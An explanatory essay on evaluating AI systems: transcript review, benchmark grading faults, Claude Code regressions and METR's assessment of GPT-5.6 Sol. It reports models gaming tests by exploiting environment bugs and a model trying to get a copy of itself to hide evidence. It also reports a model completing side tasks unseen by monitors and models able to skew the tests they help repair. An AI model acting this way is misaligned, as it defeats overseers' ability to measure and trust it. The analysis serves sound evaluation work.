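Random reading works much better when the fault the grader misses is common. If the rubric doesn't mention stock apologies and 5% of the passed replies contain one, a random sample of 100 passed replies will almost certainly include several. A sensible way to spend 33 hours is therefore to read some flagged transcripts, to catch rare faults that the grader detects, and some passed ones, to catch common faults that it misses. Neither is likely to catch a rare fault that the grader misses.

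A fault that persists is more likely to be found over time. If every weekly batch of 10,000 transcripts contains ten bad ones, a reader who checks 1% of each batch has an even chance of seeing one within seven weeks, though customers might well complain sooner.

### What readers found in the transcripts

Anthropic's guide to evaluating agents describes several corrections. The largest is the CORE-Bench case, in which a researcher's investigation led to a score rising from 42% to 95%. In another, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that some tasks in its own benchmark asked agents to reach a stated score but the grading required them to exceed it, so models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them.

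In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 failed a simulated airline task because it found a loophole in the booking policy. Its solution was better for the customer than the one the test's designers expected. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing, leaves out the airline results from this benchmark because the benchmark's maintainers had not yet added fixes for such loopholes.

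Those graders were too harsh, but in some of Anthropic's internal tests the scores were too high. Claude could look at a record of changes left over from earlier attempts at the same task, which gave it an unfair advantage. Most people would start by reading failed runs, and a team that reads only those could easily miss a fault like this.

These examples mostly concern fixed checks, task wording and leftover files, so a team would need to read transcripts even if it used no model grader. Scores can reveal some faults. Anthropic says that a task is usually broken if a leading model fails it in all of 100 attempts. There is no equally simple sign that a task is too easy to pass in an unintended way.

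Anthropic recommends sorting through user feedback constantly and reading a sample of transcripts every week, although it warns that reading transcripts is slow, coverage is uneven and reviewers tire.

### Three faults in Claude Code

That last piece of advice applied to Anthropic in the spring of 2026, when users complained that Claude Code, its programming agent, had become worse. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes in the software around the models.

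| Change | In effect | What earlier checks showed | What exposed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 – April 7 | Slightly worse results and much shorter waits | Users said the product felt less intelligent |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 – April 10 | No fault | Users reported forgetfulness and repetition |
| An instruction to write less | April 16 – April 20 | No decline over several weeks of testing | Broader tests during the investigation |

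The reduced reasoning lasted longest, at 34 days, although Anthropic's tests had measured its effect correctly. The company thought a small loss of quality was worth the shorter waits, but many users disagreed. It added notices explaining how to change the setting, but most people kept the default. Better grading would not have prevented this, because the mistake was in judging how much the lost quality mattered.

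The bug is a better example of a problem that tests missed. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to reduce cost. Instead, it deleted reasoning on every later turn, so the model worked with less and less memory of why it had made its earlier choices. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests and tests of the whole product, and Anthropic's own staff had used it without catching the bug.

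A test that starts with a clean session and runs straight through would never trigger the bug, however often the team ran it. Anthropic recommends clean starts because leftover files gave Claude its unfair advantage, but a suite with only clean starts and no breaks leaves out customers who pause a session and resume it later. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard for staff to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

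The instruction to write less limited the model's final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more detail. Anthropic's usual tests showed no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for two models. Detecting a drop that small takes many runs. If a model passes 80% of tasks and the true drop is 3 points, a team needs about 2,900 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Running both versions on the same tasks would reduce that number.

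Anthropic does not say whether model graders scored any of these tests, and an ordinary software bug deleted the reasoning, so the episode provides little evidence about the accuracy of model graders. It does show that continuous evaluation, even alongside several other kinds of check, can miss a fault in a situation nobody thought to test.

Anthropic credits users with finding the problems, especially those who posted specific examples that its engineers could reproduce. It had begun investigating in early March, but at first it could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problem. The independent developer Willison (2026) noted in a blog entry that two months of complaints had reflected real problems. Users do sometimes report a decline when the product hasn't changed, however. Chen and colleagues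 found that visitors to Chatbot Arena grew harsher toward models that had stayed the same.

A similar incident had happened before. *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on Anthropic's status page, records an investigation into degraded output that ended in September 2025.

Some of the remedies in 2026 added more automated testing by running a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Others put more people in the customer's position. More staff now have to use the exact public version, and changes that might reduce quality will reach users gradually, after a trial period. Both kinds of remedy cost money and slow down releases, which reduces the time continuous evaluation is supposed to save.

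### One set of runs, three scores

Reading transcripts can also change what a score means. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that gave three very different results for the same runs.

METR gives a model software tasks that take skilled people anything from a few minutes to a day, then estimates the model's "time horizon", the length of task it would complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

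| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model tries ten tasks that each take a person eight hours. It solves three properly, cheats on five and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30%, so the horizon is probably below eight hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80% and the horizon is well above eight hours. Excluding the five cheating runs gives a rate of 60%, but from only five results. In METR's data, excluding cheating runs removed every result for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so the upper end of the interval rose to more than five years of full-time work.

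A team that recorded only passes and failures would have got the figure of more than 270 hours. Transformer's news report *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* put the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The model therefore looks either ordinary or far ahead of its competitors, depending on the scoring rule.

Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for a customer who wants honest work, but it can understate the model's capability, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it properly. METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so stricter instructions could change the measured horizon even if the model's skill stayed the same.

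METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and other test results that OpenAI had shared to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. That conclusion still depended on people's judgment, even after more than 100 automatically run tasks.

The evaluation was not fully independent. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information.

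### A model that helps to test itself

Developers also use models to build and repair the tests. In its February 2026 system card, Anthropic said it had used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyze the results and fix problems "under time pressure". A model with harmful goals could in principle use that access to influence its results.

Anthropic judged the risk to be low because it thinks its current training methods are unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, consistent goals of its own, and because it found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

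The second reason is partly circular, because some of the tests that found no evidence may have run on infrastructure that the model had helped to repair. The argument is stronger because the system card also draws on staff's experience with the model in internal trials, studies of its internal workings, and external testing by the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Andon Labs. These sources are more useful if they don't share code or data with Anthropic's own tests.

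A model can cause problems without having harmful goals. If it has to get a broken test running again, it might loosen the check. Wahi's optimizer got a better result by replacing a rubric with a placeholder, which shows that a program can improve a number by damaging the measurement. Errors in infrastructure can also spread further than errors in grading, because a faulty scoring program can affect every test that uses it, while misreading one transcript makes only one score wrong.

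Anthropic acknowledges that teams with tight schedules may accept code changes they don't fully understand, and says it is monitoring the risk and developing safeguards. Any team could run an older model through the tests before and after each repair. If its scores move by more than chance would explain, the repair has changed the test. A person could also read every change to the grading code, which is usually far shorter than the transcripts it grades.

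The same system card describes a decision that people had to make because automated tests could not settle it. Anthropic's safety policy requires stronger protections for a model that could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Deciding whether Claude Opus 4.5 could do so had already required careful judgment. Opus 4.6 roughly reached the limits Anthropic had set on the automated tests for ruling this out, so the company relied mainly on its staff's impressions of the model and an internal survey. None of the 16 respondents thought the model could fully replace such a researcher with the tools then available or expected soon, although some thought it might with sufficiently powerful ones.

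Sixteen employees are a small group with a stake in the result, and their answers depend on how each person imagines those tools. Anthropic seems to have recognized this weakness. It had already committed to writing a report on the sabotage risk from each new leading model, so that its compliance would not depend on a judgment this difficult and subjective.

### The case for letting models read

None of these cases shows that a team would do better without automated evaluation. Few organizations would pay for the 1,667 hours it would take to read all 10,000 transcripts. Without a grader, the shop would probably read 100 and ignore the rest. Anthropic's safety assessment of Opus 4.6 used automated audits to examine thousands of transcripts. At ten minutes each, a person would need about 167 hours to read each thousand. Tools such as Petri can also put a model into situations that seldom arise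 in ordinary use, which someone reading transcripts at random would probably miss.

Human reviewers missed the Claude Code bug as well. Anthropic later gave the faulty change to its automated code reviewer, along with the related code needed to understand it. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but Anthropic chose the example knowing it contained a bug, and did not report how often the reviewer raises false alarms on correct code.

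Automated tests were also better than people at finding the harm from the instruction to write less. A 3-point drop would give someone who assigns the agent 20 tasks a week about one extra failure every two weeks, too few to notice among the ordinary ones. Users could tell Anthropic that something was wrong, but only repeated tests with single lines removed showed that this instruction was partly responsible.

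Models can read more transcripts than people can check, so it is important to know what the models miss. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was better than its predecessors at completing suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors. A monitor that worked well on one model may therefore miss more of what the next one does, as the shop's grader missed more of the new agent's persuasive errors.

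METR faced this problem when it interpreted what OpenAI had told it about GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI monitored its own use of the model extensively and shared incidents in which the model had misbehaved, including attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. None of these incidents was an error by a model grader. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed them, because a company that catches clumsy misconduct would probably catch some more serious kinds too. It also credited OpenAI with not training the model to hide its intentions from anyone reading its reasoning.

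If the next model produces fewer such incidents, it may be better behaved or better at avoiding the monitor. METR thinks outsiders cannot tell which is true from an ordinary pre-release evaluation, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems. A developer with that access could at least test its monitor by planting known misconduct among the transcripts and counting how many cases the monitor catches, although planted cases resemble only misconduct that someone has already imagined.
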